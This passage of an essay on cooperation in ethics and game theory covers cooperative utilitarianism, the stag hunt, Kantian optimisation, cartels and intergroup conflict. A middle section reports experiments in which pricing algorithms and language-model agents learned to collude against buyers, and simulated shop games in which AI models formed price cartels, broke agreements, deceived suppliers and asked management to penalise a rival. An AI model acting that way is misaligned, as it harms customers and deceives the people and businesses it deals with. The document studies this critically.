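1. be ready to take part in a joint effort;
2. identify the others who are willing and able to take part;
3. find out how everyone else will behave;
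4. work out the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour;
5. do their own part in the plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow cooperative utilitarianism, they push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is in a group of one, whose best plan is not to push. If both are selfish and neither pushes, neither has satisfied the theory, because neither was willing to cooperate. The proof doesn't apply to cooperative utilitarianism because not pushing is no longer enough to satisfy the theory.

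For Regan, cooperators share a goal, understand the situation and have no false beliefs about one another. If both agents push because each mistakenly believes that it serves their own interests, they get 10 but haven't cooperated, so counting pushes doesn't measure cooperation in this sense. The theory also doesn't require them to cooperate as much as possible. If the outcome where only one of them pushes is worth 4, and the others are worth 3 and 0, their best plan is for only one to push.

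### Circularity and other objections

The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar idea in the 1930s, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. To identify Poof as a cooperator, Whiff must check that Poof has correctly identified the cooperators, who may include Whiff. But whether Whiff is a cooperator depends on whether Whiff is right about Poof.

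Checking that the other agent is willing isn't enough. Poof might be willing but misjudge the best plan and leave the button alone, while Whiff pushes and gets 0. Whiff could check Poof's work for mistakes, but Poof might then make a mistake while checking Whiff's. If they add another check to catch mistakes in the checking, they could make mistakes in that one too, and a step in which each agent checks for mistakes in that same step would be circular.

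Regan replies with a procedure in which each agent starts with a list of everyone as a possible cooperator. The agent first removes anyone who won't act on their own conclusions. The agent then works out the best plan for those who remain, removes anyone who has made a mistake so far, and repeats this until there are no more mistakes to find. Finally, the agent checks whether anyone on the list is going to go through the steps again. If so, the agent does too, and removes those who don't. If not, everyone stops and carries out the plan.

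The last check avoids the circle because it concerns what the others do, not what they ought to do. Regan proves that the procedure always ends, that its followers identify one another correctly, and that they get the best results available to them as a group.

Two agents who have finished checking still have to match each other's choice, but now only about when to stop. They can both stop or both go round again, and either is correct.

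A more practical objection is that nobody can know this much about other people. Regan says that the theory defines what is right, and that in practice people can be willing to cooperate, estimate how many others are willing, guess what the rest will do, and act on the best plan. He adds that a cooperator doesn't need to predict what another cooperator will do, only that the other will act on their own conclusions. But this still requires judging the other person's motives, beliefs and reasoning, which may be harder than predicting whether they will push a button.

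Regan admits that in some cases Whiff can't form a correct belief about whether Poof is willing, because believing that Poof is willing would make Poof unwilling, and believing the opposite would make Poof willing. Regan isn't sure how to answer this problem. Applying the theory can also do harm in itself. In Regan's example, a mad telepath will blow up Macy's department store if Whiff uses the procedure. The definition of adaptability ignores such effects, and Regan argues that no theory can be perfect in this respect, because a theory that requires only acts can't be adaptable, and one that requires anything more could provoke a telepath.

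Sobel doubts that Regan's cooperative utilitarianism changes what anyone should do. Cooperative and act utilitarianism both seem to require Whiff to match Poof, whether Poof pushes or not. If so, cooperative utilitarianism doesn't solve coordination problems that act utilitarianism fails to solve. The theories differ in how they judge the pair. If neither agent pushes, both have done what act utilitarianism requires, but at least one has failed to do what cooperative utilitarianism requires.

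A simpler way to reach a similar judgement is to place obligations on groups as well as individuals, a proposal by the philosopher Earl Conee that Sobel describes. Whiff and Poof can then each do the right thing while the pair does the wrong thing, because together they could have produced 10. This identifies the failure but leaves open what Whiff should do about it.

### The stag hunt

Whiff should push even if Poof is slightly more likely not to. But in other games with the same structure, cooperating is a bad bet unless the partner is very likely to join in. One example is a Stag Hunt in which a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone is worth 0.

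If the other hunter joins in with probability q, hunting the stag has an expected value of 4q to a self-interested hunter, while hunting a hare is worth 3. The stag is the better choice only if q is above 3/4. If q is 1/2, for example, hunting the stag has an expected value of 2.

The threshold is lower for a hunter who wants the highest total. The total is 8 if both hunt the stag, 3 if only one does and 6 if neither does. The expected total is therefore 3 + 5q from hunting the stag and 6 − 3q from hunting a hare, so the stag is better if q is above 3/8. If q is between 3/8 and 3/4, a hunter who cares equally about both hunters should take a risk that a selfish one would refuse, because choosing the hare might leave a willing partner with nothing.

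More cooperation can also lower the average payoff before raising it. Suppose hunters from a large population pair up at random and a share x of them hunt the stag. The average payoff is then 4x² + 3(1 − x).

| Share hunting the stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 3 |
| **37.5%** | 2.44 |
| **75%** | 3 |
| **100%** | 4 |

A campaign that persuades half of a population of hare hunters to hunt the stag lowers the average payoff from 3 to 2.5. If people copy whoever does better, the new stag hunters will go back to hunting hares, since they average 2 and the hare hunters still get 3. The campaign would succeed if it persuaded more than three-quarters of the population.

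### Rules for an ideal world

The rule "do your part in the best joint plan" goes wrong because it bases Whiff's choice on the assumption that Poof will comply. Derek Parfit called this kind of complaint the ideal-world objection. It applies to any view on which the right rules are those that would have the best results if everyone followed them. If everyone renounced violence, for example, nobody would need protection from it, but in the actual world, people who renounce it may be unable to protect anyone from those who haven't.

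An obvious remedy is to allow exceptions, such as using force to stop an attacker, but Parfit noticed that this creates a new problem. If everyone followed the rule "never use violence, but if anyone else does, kill as many people as you can", there would be no violence. This monstrous rule does as well as the sensible one if everybody complies, because nobody ever has to use the exception.

Regan had found the same difficulty in the button case. One set of rules requires both agents to push whatever happens. A second requires Poof to push whatever happens but Whiff to push only if Poof does. Both sets produce 10 if everyone complies. If Poof doesn't push, the first produces 0 and the second produces 6, because Whiff doesn't push either, but the two sets score the same on a test that assumes full compliance. Unconditional cooperation and tit for tat tied under the universal-adoption rule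 for the same reason.

Some defenders of such views judge a rule by what would happen if most people, rather than everyone, accepted it. Abelard Podgorski argues that this doesn't fix the underlying problem, which he thinks arises whenever a theory decides what someone should do by evaluating worlds that differ from theirs in ways that aren't up to them. Suppose we test the rule "hunt the stag" by assuming that 90% of people follow it. A stag hunter would then average 3.6, more than the 3 from hunting hares, so the rule passes. But if only half the population actually hunts the stag, someone who follows the rule averages 2 and would have done better hunting hares.

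Regan's theory avoids this problem if its followers identify one another correctly, because they then rely only on people who will do their part.

### Choosing what everyone should do

The economist John Roemer has worked out when it is enough for people to ask what they would want everyone to do. He calls choosing this way *Kantian optimisation*. If everyone gives the same answer, that answer is a Kantian equilibrium. Loke's ethic for machines uses the same question.

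Suppose two people fish in the same lake, and each hour of fishing brings in 12 − H fish, where H is their combined hours. If each chooses the best reply to the other's choice, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16 fish. If each instead chooses the number of hours they would like both of them to fish, each fishes for 3 hours and catches 18.

Roemer proves that a Kantian equilibrium of this sort is Pareto efficient if the game is strictly monotone. In a strictly monotone game, either every player gains whenever another player does more, or every player loses. The lake meets this condition because each fisher catches less when the other stays longer.

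To prove this, suppose that some other pair of fishing times left one fisher better off than 3 hours each and the other no worse off. If the two times differed, the person fishing less would gain if the other cut back to match. That person would then prefer this shared time to 3 hours each, which is impossible because 3 hours is the best shared time for both. If the two times were equal, one fisher would prefer that shared time to 3 hours each, which is impossible for the same reason. When everyone gains from others doing more, the same argument works with the person who does the most.

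People in different circumstances may want to make different choices. In that case, Roemer has each person ask whether they would like everyone to change their effort by the same proportion. If nobody wants such a change, and everyone is making some effort, the result is again efficient in a strictly monotone game.

The prisoner's dilemma is strictly monotone, because a player always gains when the other is more likely to cooperate. Kantian optimisers both cooperate when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, but when the payoffs are 10, 4, 1 and 0, each cooperates with probability 0.8, the best probability for both to use. This outcome is efficient only among plans in which the players choose independently, because they would do better by taking turns to cooperate.

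The button case doesn't meet Roemer's condition, because Poof's pushing helps if Whiff pushes and does harm if Whiff doesn't. Kantian optimisers still both push and get 10, so the condition isn't necessary for a good result. But suppose the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best shared probability of pushing is then 0.8, which gives an expected value of 3.2. They could get 4 if they agreed that only one of them would push.

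Roemer's result also assumes that everyone reasons this way, and he accepts that people need to trust one another before they will. If one fisher keeps to 3 hours and the other is self-interested, the second does best by fishing for 4.5 hours, and catches 20.25 while the first catches 13.5. The total of 33.75 is still higher than the 32 they would catch if both were self-interested. But if Whiff pushes because that is what both should do, and Poof doesn't, they get 0.

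## Sellers who cooperate at buyers' expense

Roemer's two fishers both catch more when each spends fewer hours on the lake. Two sellers can similarly raise their profits by each bringing less to market, but their customers then pay more.

Suppose that two firms sell the same product, which costs 20 a unit to make. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm can cooperate with the other by selling 20 units, or defect by selling 26.67. If both sell 20, the price is 60, so each firm makes 40 on each of its 20 units, or 800. If both sell 26.67, the price falls to 46.67 and each makes 711. These are the profits, with Row's first:

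| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 800, 800 | 667, 889 |
| **Row defects** | 889, 667 | 711, 711 |

This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation gives the firms their highest total profit, 1,600, compared with 1,556 if one defects and 1,422 if both do. Under all three versions of the cooperation-maximising rule, the firms should sell 20 each. Roemer's question leads to the same answer, since each firm would like both of them to sell 20.

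The buyers are outsiders in this game. Economists measure a buyer's benefit as the most that the buyer would have paid minus the price. At a price of 60, the 40 units sold are worth between 60 and 100 each to the people who buy them. The average benefit is therefore 20 a unit, and the total is 800. Adding this to the firms' profits gives social welfare (all figures are rounded):

| | Price | Firms' total profit | Buyers' benefit | Social welfare |
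|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both defect** | 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| **One defects** | 53.33 | 1,556 | 1,089 | 2,644 |
| **Both cooperate** | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

Every step towards cooperation raises the firms' total profit and lowers social welfare. When both firms switch from defecting to cooperating, they gain 178 between them and the buyers lose 622.

Most of the buyers' loss is the extra 13.33 they pay on each of the 40 units they still buy. This comes to 533, which goes to the firms, so it doesn't change total welfare. Welfare falls because the firms sell 13.33 fewer units. Buyers valued those units at 53.33 each on average, and each would have cost 20 to make, so the loss is 33.33 per unit, or 444 in total.

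The customers lose about 3.50 for every 1 that the firms' owners gain. Someone might still welcome the transfer if the owners were much poorer than their customers, but it is a wasteful way to help them.

Mutual defection is the best outcome only among those in this matrix. If each firm sold 40 units, the price would equal the cost of 20, social welfare would rise to 3,200, and the firms would make no profit.

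### Why the law forbids this cooperation

Firms that agree to keep prices up form a cartel, and in the United States people who take part in one can go to prison. Daniel Glad, head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code* that such agreements take money from customers and work from rivals who would have won it. The law requires competitors to compete, which means defecting in the matrix above.

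The Justice Department also rewards firms for defecting from a cartel. Since 1993, the first company to report one and cooperate with investigators has been able to escape criminal conviction, along with its cooperating employees. This gives each member a reason to confess before the others do, much like the offer to the two prisoners. According to Glad, the department has uncovered more international cartels through this policy than through any of its other criminal tools. Employees can now also profit by reporting a cartel before their company does. In January 2026 the department announced its first reward to a whistleblower, $1 million for information about rigged bids in online auctions of used vehicles.

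Like the firms, the original prisoners, Tanya and Cinque, are better off if they cooperate, in their case by both staying silent. But the payoff matrix doesn't include the bank they robbed or the people they might rob next. If prison would prevent another robbery, everyone else may be better off when both confess. If the prisoners were innocent, or had broken an unjust law, their silence might serve the public too. The prisoners' payoffs could be the same in all these cases.

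### Pricing programs that learn to punish

A cartel's members are always tempted to sell more than they agreed, but repeated dealings can deter them. Suppose there are two firms, and each threatens to defect forever once the other does. A firm that defects gains 89 immediately but loses 89 in every later round, so it has no reason to defect if the chance of another round is always at least 50%.

Managers who agree to such an arrangement are breaking the law, but pricing software might arrive at it without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with two simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each firm's program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each possible price, given the two prices in the previous round. After every round, it updated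 one entry using the profit it had just made and its current estimate of the profit to follow. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on.

The programs chose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above what a monopolist would charge. They started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't exchange messages. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and normally ended a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

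They then measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the monopoly level. The average was between 70% and 90%, depending on how quickly the programs learned and how much they experimented. It was lower with three or four firms, but still substantial.

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes undercutting unprofitable. Without such a scheme, two programs might both charge too much because they were badly trained, when either could earn more by undercutting the other. The programs did learn a scheme of this kind. If one firm cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

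To check this explanation, Calvano and colleagues made punishment impossible or ineffective. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. When the programs valued the next round's profit at 35% of this round's, the profit measure fell from over 80% to 16%.

Like tit for tat, these programs cooperated conditionally, retaliating and then forgiving. Here those qualities helped the firms keep overcharging their customers.

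The main weakness of this evidence is that the programs learned slowly. With middling settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, or about 590 days for firms that changed their prices every minute. Calvano and colleagues say that prices began to rise much earlier, but they present the result as a proof of concept and leave the timing open.

### Language models that set prices

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't need this long period of trial and error because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent knew its firm's costs, saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run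 profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding, and the agents didn't know their competitor was a machine.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices than the second, and to total profits close to a monopolist's.

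The agents may have overcharged because they wanted to avoid a price war. Among 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes, Fish and colleagues found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers reset the markets to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This shows that worrying about a price war can raise prices, but not how much of the original overcharging the worry explains.

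The definition of collusion here is broader than Calvano's, covering any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without people designing them to. Fish and colleagues also found signs that agents punished price cuts, as they tended to respond with lower prices over several rounds. But some firms charged more than a monopolist would. Two firms that both do this would earn more if both charged less, so successful collusion can't be the whole explanation.

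*Sticky Collusion* (2026) shows how much the definition of collusion can matter. It describes a pilot in the same market with GPT-6-Luna, a newer model. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. The pilot counted collusion as starting in the second round in which both firms charged between about $1.70 and $2.32. Collusion formed in three of five markets. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level and were apparently too high to meet the definition. When a newly started agent took over one of the colluding firms, it opened with such a high price that the market no longer counted as collusive, although buyers did not benefit.

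A second pilot used a double auction, in which buyers make bids and sellers name asking prices. The five sellers could chat with one another, and they all asked the same price every hour. Yet goods sold for between $86.68 and $90.50 in all but one session, close to the competitive price of $90, and for $97.13 in the other. Identical asking prices are therefore not enough to show that buyers are paying too much. Both pilots were small, but they illustrate why counting cases of coordination is a poor way to measure harm.

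In another set of double auctions, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that markets of language models approach the competitive outcome less well than markets of people, and treats collusion as one of several possible obstacles. Firms can also limit competition without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market by specialising, without messaging each other.

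### Agents that run shops

In other tests the agents make explicit agreements. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Collusion in these games includes agreeing on minimum prices or on who will sell which products.

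One series of games involved Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for its rival to be fined or disqualified.

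Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. It also broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Customers were better off, if only by a cent a bottle, when the models broke their promises to keep prices up. We might still count the broken promises against the models, since an agent that lies to its competitors may also lie to its owner or customers.

Collusion has varied a good deal between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. The company's next test, of another Anthropic model, found price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). By September, the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion among the three models in four Arena games, although all three deceived suppliers. Four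 games are too few to show that the problem has gone away, but they show that capable models don't always form cartels when they can.

### Would this happen in real markets?

Fish and colleagues think language models remove two of the main reasons for doubting the earlier results, because firms don't have to pay for a long training period and the models can work in many different markets. Some airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Fish and colleagues got similar results when they added noise, made demand unequal or gave the firms different algorithms, and when they used the newer GPT-5.2.

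They also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms. This is consistent with collusion, but a pricing tool could also raise markups by estimating more accurately what a firm's customers will pay.

The shop simulations are weaker evidence about real businesses. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the games gave individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing models. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replied that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

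Together, the experiments make it plausible that pricing agents could overcharge buyers without anyone telling them to. They don't show how often this happens in real markets, where new competitors may enter and managers can overrule the software.

### The law on pricing algorithms

The law easily covers software that carries out an agreement between people. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes a British case in which two firms selling celebrity posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their software to undercut everyone else. When the software malfunctioned, an employee of one firm emailed the other to complain.

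Programs that learn on their own to keep prices high are a harder case for the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires what Glad calls "a meeting of the minds". Calvano's programs exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to collude, so it is hard to say who agreed to what.

Competitors who use the same pricing service fall between these two cases. Glad said that the legal analysis starts with whether each firm understood that its confidential data would shape the prices recommended to the other. The same question could apply to a shared language model as well as to older software.

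US courts have reached different results in such cases. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing claim involving the software company Yardi to proceed. Courts dismissed the claims in two cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *US DOJ Signals Criminal Risk for AI Powered Pricing Tools* that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

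The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which provides software to landlords, shows that regulators can restrict such tools without banning them. The November 2025 judgment requires RealPage to use only rental data that is at least twelve months old and bars it from reporting rents for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor oversees the company.

California's *AB 325* makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing another business into adopting a price that the algorithm recommends. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Governor Newsom signed the law on 6 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026.

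The definition covers software that two or more people use to process a competitor's data for purposes such as recommending or setting prices, according to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*. Both firms in Fish's experiment used GPT-4, and both agents saw the competitor's prices, so the model might meet this definition. But neither firm conspired with the other or coerced it, so the law's two prohibitions would apparently not apply. Buyers would still pay the same high prices as if the firms had agreed on them.

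### Should buyers count as parties to the cooperation?

A defender of maximising cooperation can reply that a cartel isn't a fair test because it leaves out the buyers, and true cooperation would include everyone affected. This requirement would also rule out cooperation within one group that harms a rival group, but it doesn't determine how much a firm should sell.

Suppose each firm sells 20 units and one increases its sales to 26.67. The buyers gain 289, the firm that sells more gains 89, and the other firm loses 133. The move is cooperative towards the buyers but uncooperative towards the competitor. If the defender calls it cooperative overall because the gains are larger than the loss, they are judging social welfare by adding up the effects on everyone, and using "cooperative" only as a label for the result.

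The defender could instead count a move as cooperation only if everyone gains. Forming the cartel would then not count, because the buyers lose when the firms stop competing. Breaking it up would not count either, because the firms lose.

Everyone would be better off than under competition if the firms sold 80 units at cost and the buyers paid each firm a fixed fee of 800. The firms would get as much as they do from the cartel, and the buyers would keep 1,600 of the 3,200 total, compared with 1,422 when the firms compete. Thousands of buyers would have trouble organising this. Even if they could, they would first have to work out which quantity produces the most social welfare. A fee of 720 would also leave everyone better off than competition, so aiming for mutual gain doesn't determine how to divide the benefit either.

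A third option is to count every sale as an act of cooperation, since buyer and seller both gain from it. By this count, there is more cooperation in the market above when the firms compete, because they sell 53.33 units instead of 40. But the outcome with the most sales isn't always the best. Suppose Ann would pay up to 10 for a chair and Ben up to 5, while Cat can make one for 2 and Dan can make one for 7. If Ann buys from Dan and Ben buys from Cat, there are two sales, each with a gain of 3 for the pair to share. If Ann buys from Cat and Ben and Dan don't trade, there is one sale, but the total gain is 8 instead of 6.

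Taking more people into account can change which outcome is best. Suppose each unit made in the original market also causes 40 worth of pollution damage to people nearby. Social welfare is then 711 if both firms defect, 778 if one defects and 800 if both cooperate. The cartel is now the best of the three outcomes because it makes less of a harmful product. The firms' moves and profits are the same as before, so looking only at how well they cooperate with each other would not reveal that the best outcome had changed.

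## Groups that cooperate within and harm each other

Unlike a cartel's customers, who make no move in the firms' game, a rival group can retaliate by getting its own members to cooperate in doing the same harm. Experimenters study such conflicts with the *intergroup prisoner's dilemma* game.

Suppose that the Reds and the Blues have three members each, and each member has a token worth 2. A Red who contributes the token gives 1 to every Red, including themselves, and takes 1 from every Blue. Blues can do the same to the Reds. These are the effects of a single contribution, compared with keeping the token:

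| | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
| **Contributor** | −1 |
| **Contributor's group, including the contributor** | +1 |
| **Rival group** | −3 |
| **Both groups together** | −2 |

For the Reds alone, this is an ordinary three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each Red is better off keeping the token, but if all three contribute, each has 3 instead of 2. The next table includes the Blues. The first number in each cell is what each Red gets, and the second is what each Blue gets.

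| | Blues all keep | Blues all contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Reds all keep** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Reds all contribute** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, in which contributing is equivalent to defecting. If both groups contribute, everyone gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if neither did.

If contributing counts as cooperating, all three versions of the cooperation-maximising rule lead all six people to contribute. Six selfish people would keep their tokens and get 2 each, the highest total the game allows. The label "cooperative" is as hard to assign here as it was for the cartel. A defender could apply it to keeping the token, since that spares the Blues, but keeping the token also withholds 1 from each of two fellow Reds.

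### When people can help without harming

In this game nobody can help their own group without hurting the other, so a contribution doesn't show whether the contributor wanted to help or to hurt. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, separated the two motives by adding a second pool that helps the contributor's group without affecting the other group.

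With the payoffs above, a token in the harmless pool still costs the contributor 1 and gives their group a net gain of 1, but it raises the two groups' combined total by 1 instead of lowering it by 2. If all six people use the harmless pool, each ends up with 3. The only extra benefit the harmful pool gives the contributor's group is a lead over its rivals.

Participants contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When group members could talk to one another before playing, they contributed more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. So making a group more cooperative doesn't necessarily make it more aggressive. The result also suggests how a group can do harm without malice, because people who only want to help their own side may use the harmful pool if it is the only one available.

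Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, found a pattern of this kind among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. They measured how generous each fan was to an unknown supporter of the same club, and how strongly each fan favoured that club's supporters over the rival's when dividing money between them. The fans then played the game with only the harmful pool. Fans who were more generous to their own side contributed more to the pool, as did fans who favoured their own side more strongly.

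Böhm and colleagues offered both pools to 425 US Democratic and Republican supporters. Generous participants again contributed more to the harmful pool, but the link between generosity and contributions to the harmless pool was about four times as strong. Participants who strongly favoured their own party gave more to the harmful pool and less to the harmless one. A model including these measures accounted for only 4% of the variation in harmful contributions.

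In *Social motives in intergroup conflict*, Weisel and Zultan found that people's behaviour depended on whether the other group's actions harmed them, not on how their own actions affected the other group. If that holds outside the laboratory, a conflict could continue even if neither side particularly wants to hurt the other.

### Lying together

People can also harm outsiders by cooperating in a lie. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) paired German students to play a dice game. The first player rolled a die in private and typed in a number. The second player saw that number, then rolled in private and typed in a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so two sixes earned them €6 each. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds and was paid for one, chosen at random.

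Honest players would match in one round out of six. The researchers couldn't see individual rolls, but they could compare the number of reported matches with the number expected by chance. They also had some people play both parts alone, and changed what the second player earned in some pairs.

| | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| **Expected from honest players** | 3.3 |
| **Pairs who both earn the matching number** | 16.3 |
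| **One person playing both parts** | 11.0 |
| **Pairs whose second player earns €1 for any match** | 12.2 |
| **Pairs whose second player earns €1 whether or not they match** | 8.3 |

Pairs with equal earnings reported matches 81.5% of the time, compared with 55% for people playing alone and 16.7% expected by chance. In half of these pairs, the second player reported a match in every round. All five second players whose partner always reported a six did this, but only five of the other 15 did.

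The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that people lied for their partner's sake. These second players had nothing to gain from a match, yet they reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would. Weisel and Shalvi conclude that people felt a duty to collaborate as well as a duty to be honest, and often put collaboration first. The comparison with people playing alone is harder to interpret, because a pair's lie pays two people instead of one.

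The researchers' budget represented an employer's money. When both partners earned the same amount, a pair made €8.56 per round on average, instead of the €1.16 they would have made by reporting honestly. But the lies only moved money from the researchers to the students, so they didn't lower the total. Two inspectors who agree to pass an unsafe bridge could harm other people far more than they benefit themselves.

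Weisel and Shalvi got similar results with British students, and doubling the payments made no difference. In *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, Du, Ma and colleagues (2021) sat the players face to face and also found that working together increased lying. However, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that commitment to another person did not affect dishonesty, while commitment to an honesty oath reduced it.

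The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication by Wouda and colleagues that found a smaller effect, and a meta-analysis in which joint dishonesty was greater when rewards were larger and when more of the participants were young or male.

In Mokos and colleagues' own experiment, 144 people, mostly students in Budapest, played the second part with a partner who was really a computer program. With the ordinary payments, participants showed no significant sign of cheating, reporting a median of 3 matches in 20 rounds whether the program's numbers looked honest or inflated. When a win also brought a small donation to a charity, the median rose to 4 with the honest-looking partner and 5 with the dishonest-looking one, both significantly more than chance. Mokos and colleagues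 suggest that their biology and psychology students may have cared less about money than the economics students in the original study, and that the rewards may have been too small.

People evidently don't always lie when a partner stands to gain from it. The charity result suggests that people lie more readily when they can tell themselves that lying helps a good cause, and loyalty to a group could give them the same excuse.

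### How generosity and hostility could evolve together

Generosity to one's group and hostility to outsiders both put the individual at a disadvantage, so it is puzzling that evolution would favour either. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argue that the two could have evolved together. In their model, people are either altruistic towards their own group or not, and either *parochial*, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight in wars, because the rest are unwilling to risk their lives or are not hostile to outsiders.

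Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups with 26 members in each generation. Every generation goes through these steps:

1. Each group meets another. The more tolerant people there are in both, the more likely the meeting is to be peaceful. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant members of the two groups benefit from one another.
2. A hostile meeting can lead to war. War is more likely when one group has a much larger share of fighters than the other, since evenly matched groups avoid it. Fighters die on both sides. If the stronger group wins, it also kills some of the losers' other members, and its own offspring replace the dead.
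3. Each altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares equally.
4. Members have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the children move to another group.

An altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back less than a tenth of it, and parochial people miss the gains from peaceful meetings. Both traits therefore become less common within every group. But groups with many parochial altruists tend to win their wars and fill the defeated groups' places with their own children. Neither trait could survive without the other in this model, because both spread through winning wars and only people with both traits fight.

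The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruistic and 15% parochial. In the warlike state, both shares were about 85%. The payoffs below are rough estimates based on these shares and the model's standard settings, and they exclude deaths in war.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| **Meetings between groups that are hostile** | 24% | 75% |
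| **Average net gain from contributions within groups** | 0.0015 | 0.0085 |
| **Average gain from peaceful meetings between groups** | 0.014 | 0.0001 |

People in the warlike state contribute much more to their own groups but gain only about 0.009 each overall, compared with about 0.016 in the peaceful state. War also kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. These payoffs measure success in having children, not well-being, so they don't settle which state is morally better. But ranking the states by contributions within groups would get the order wrong even by the model's own measure.

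According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the model implausible as an account of human genes because of the extra assumptions Choi and Bowles made to fit it to early human life. Choi and Bowles had acknowledged that there was no evidence for the genes in their model, and that teaching can override hostility to outsiders. Researchers also disagree about how much conflict between groups contributed to human cooperation, according to the review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. Rival theories emphasise the need to raise children or find food together.

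The model might still describe attitudes that people learn, in which case conflict should make them both more altruistic and more parochial. Two studies each support half of this prediction. Böhm and colleagues tested it among the Nyangatom, an Ethiopian people who often fight their neighbours. Those living near a hostile border were more generous to other Nyangatom than those living further away, but they didn't favour their own group more strongly. In the other study, 236 Americans favoured their own side slightly more when they saw more conflict with the other side, but they weren't more generous to their own side.

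The American study also found that the same person could be more hostile to some groups than to others, which the model doesn't allow. In four of the five studies, people who were more generous to their own group tended to be *less* biased against outsiders. Among the Nyangatom, there was no link. Generosity and hostility can occur together, but neither seems to require the other.

### Making the group include everyone

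An obvious remedy is to enlarge the group to include everyone. If the Reds and Blues saw themselves as a single group of six, they would have no reason to contribute a token, because each contribution would leave the group 2 worse off overall.

About half of the measurements in Böhm's five studies fell into the categories for people who treat their own group and the other group roughly equally, so many people already seem willing to do this. But that willingness may not be enough if each subgroup does better when its members cooperate only with each other.

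Suppose the Reds and Blues give up the harmful pool, and each person can put their token either into their own group's harmless pool or into one that serves everybody. A token in the group's pool still gives 1 to each of three people. A token in the shared pool gives 0.75 to each of six, so it produces 4.5 instead of 3. If everyone in a group makes the same choice, these are the payoffs per Red and per Blue:

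| | Blues use the shared pool | Blues use their own pool |
|---|---|---|
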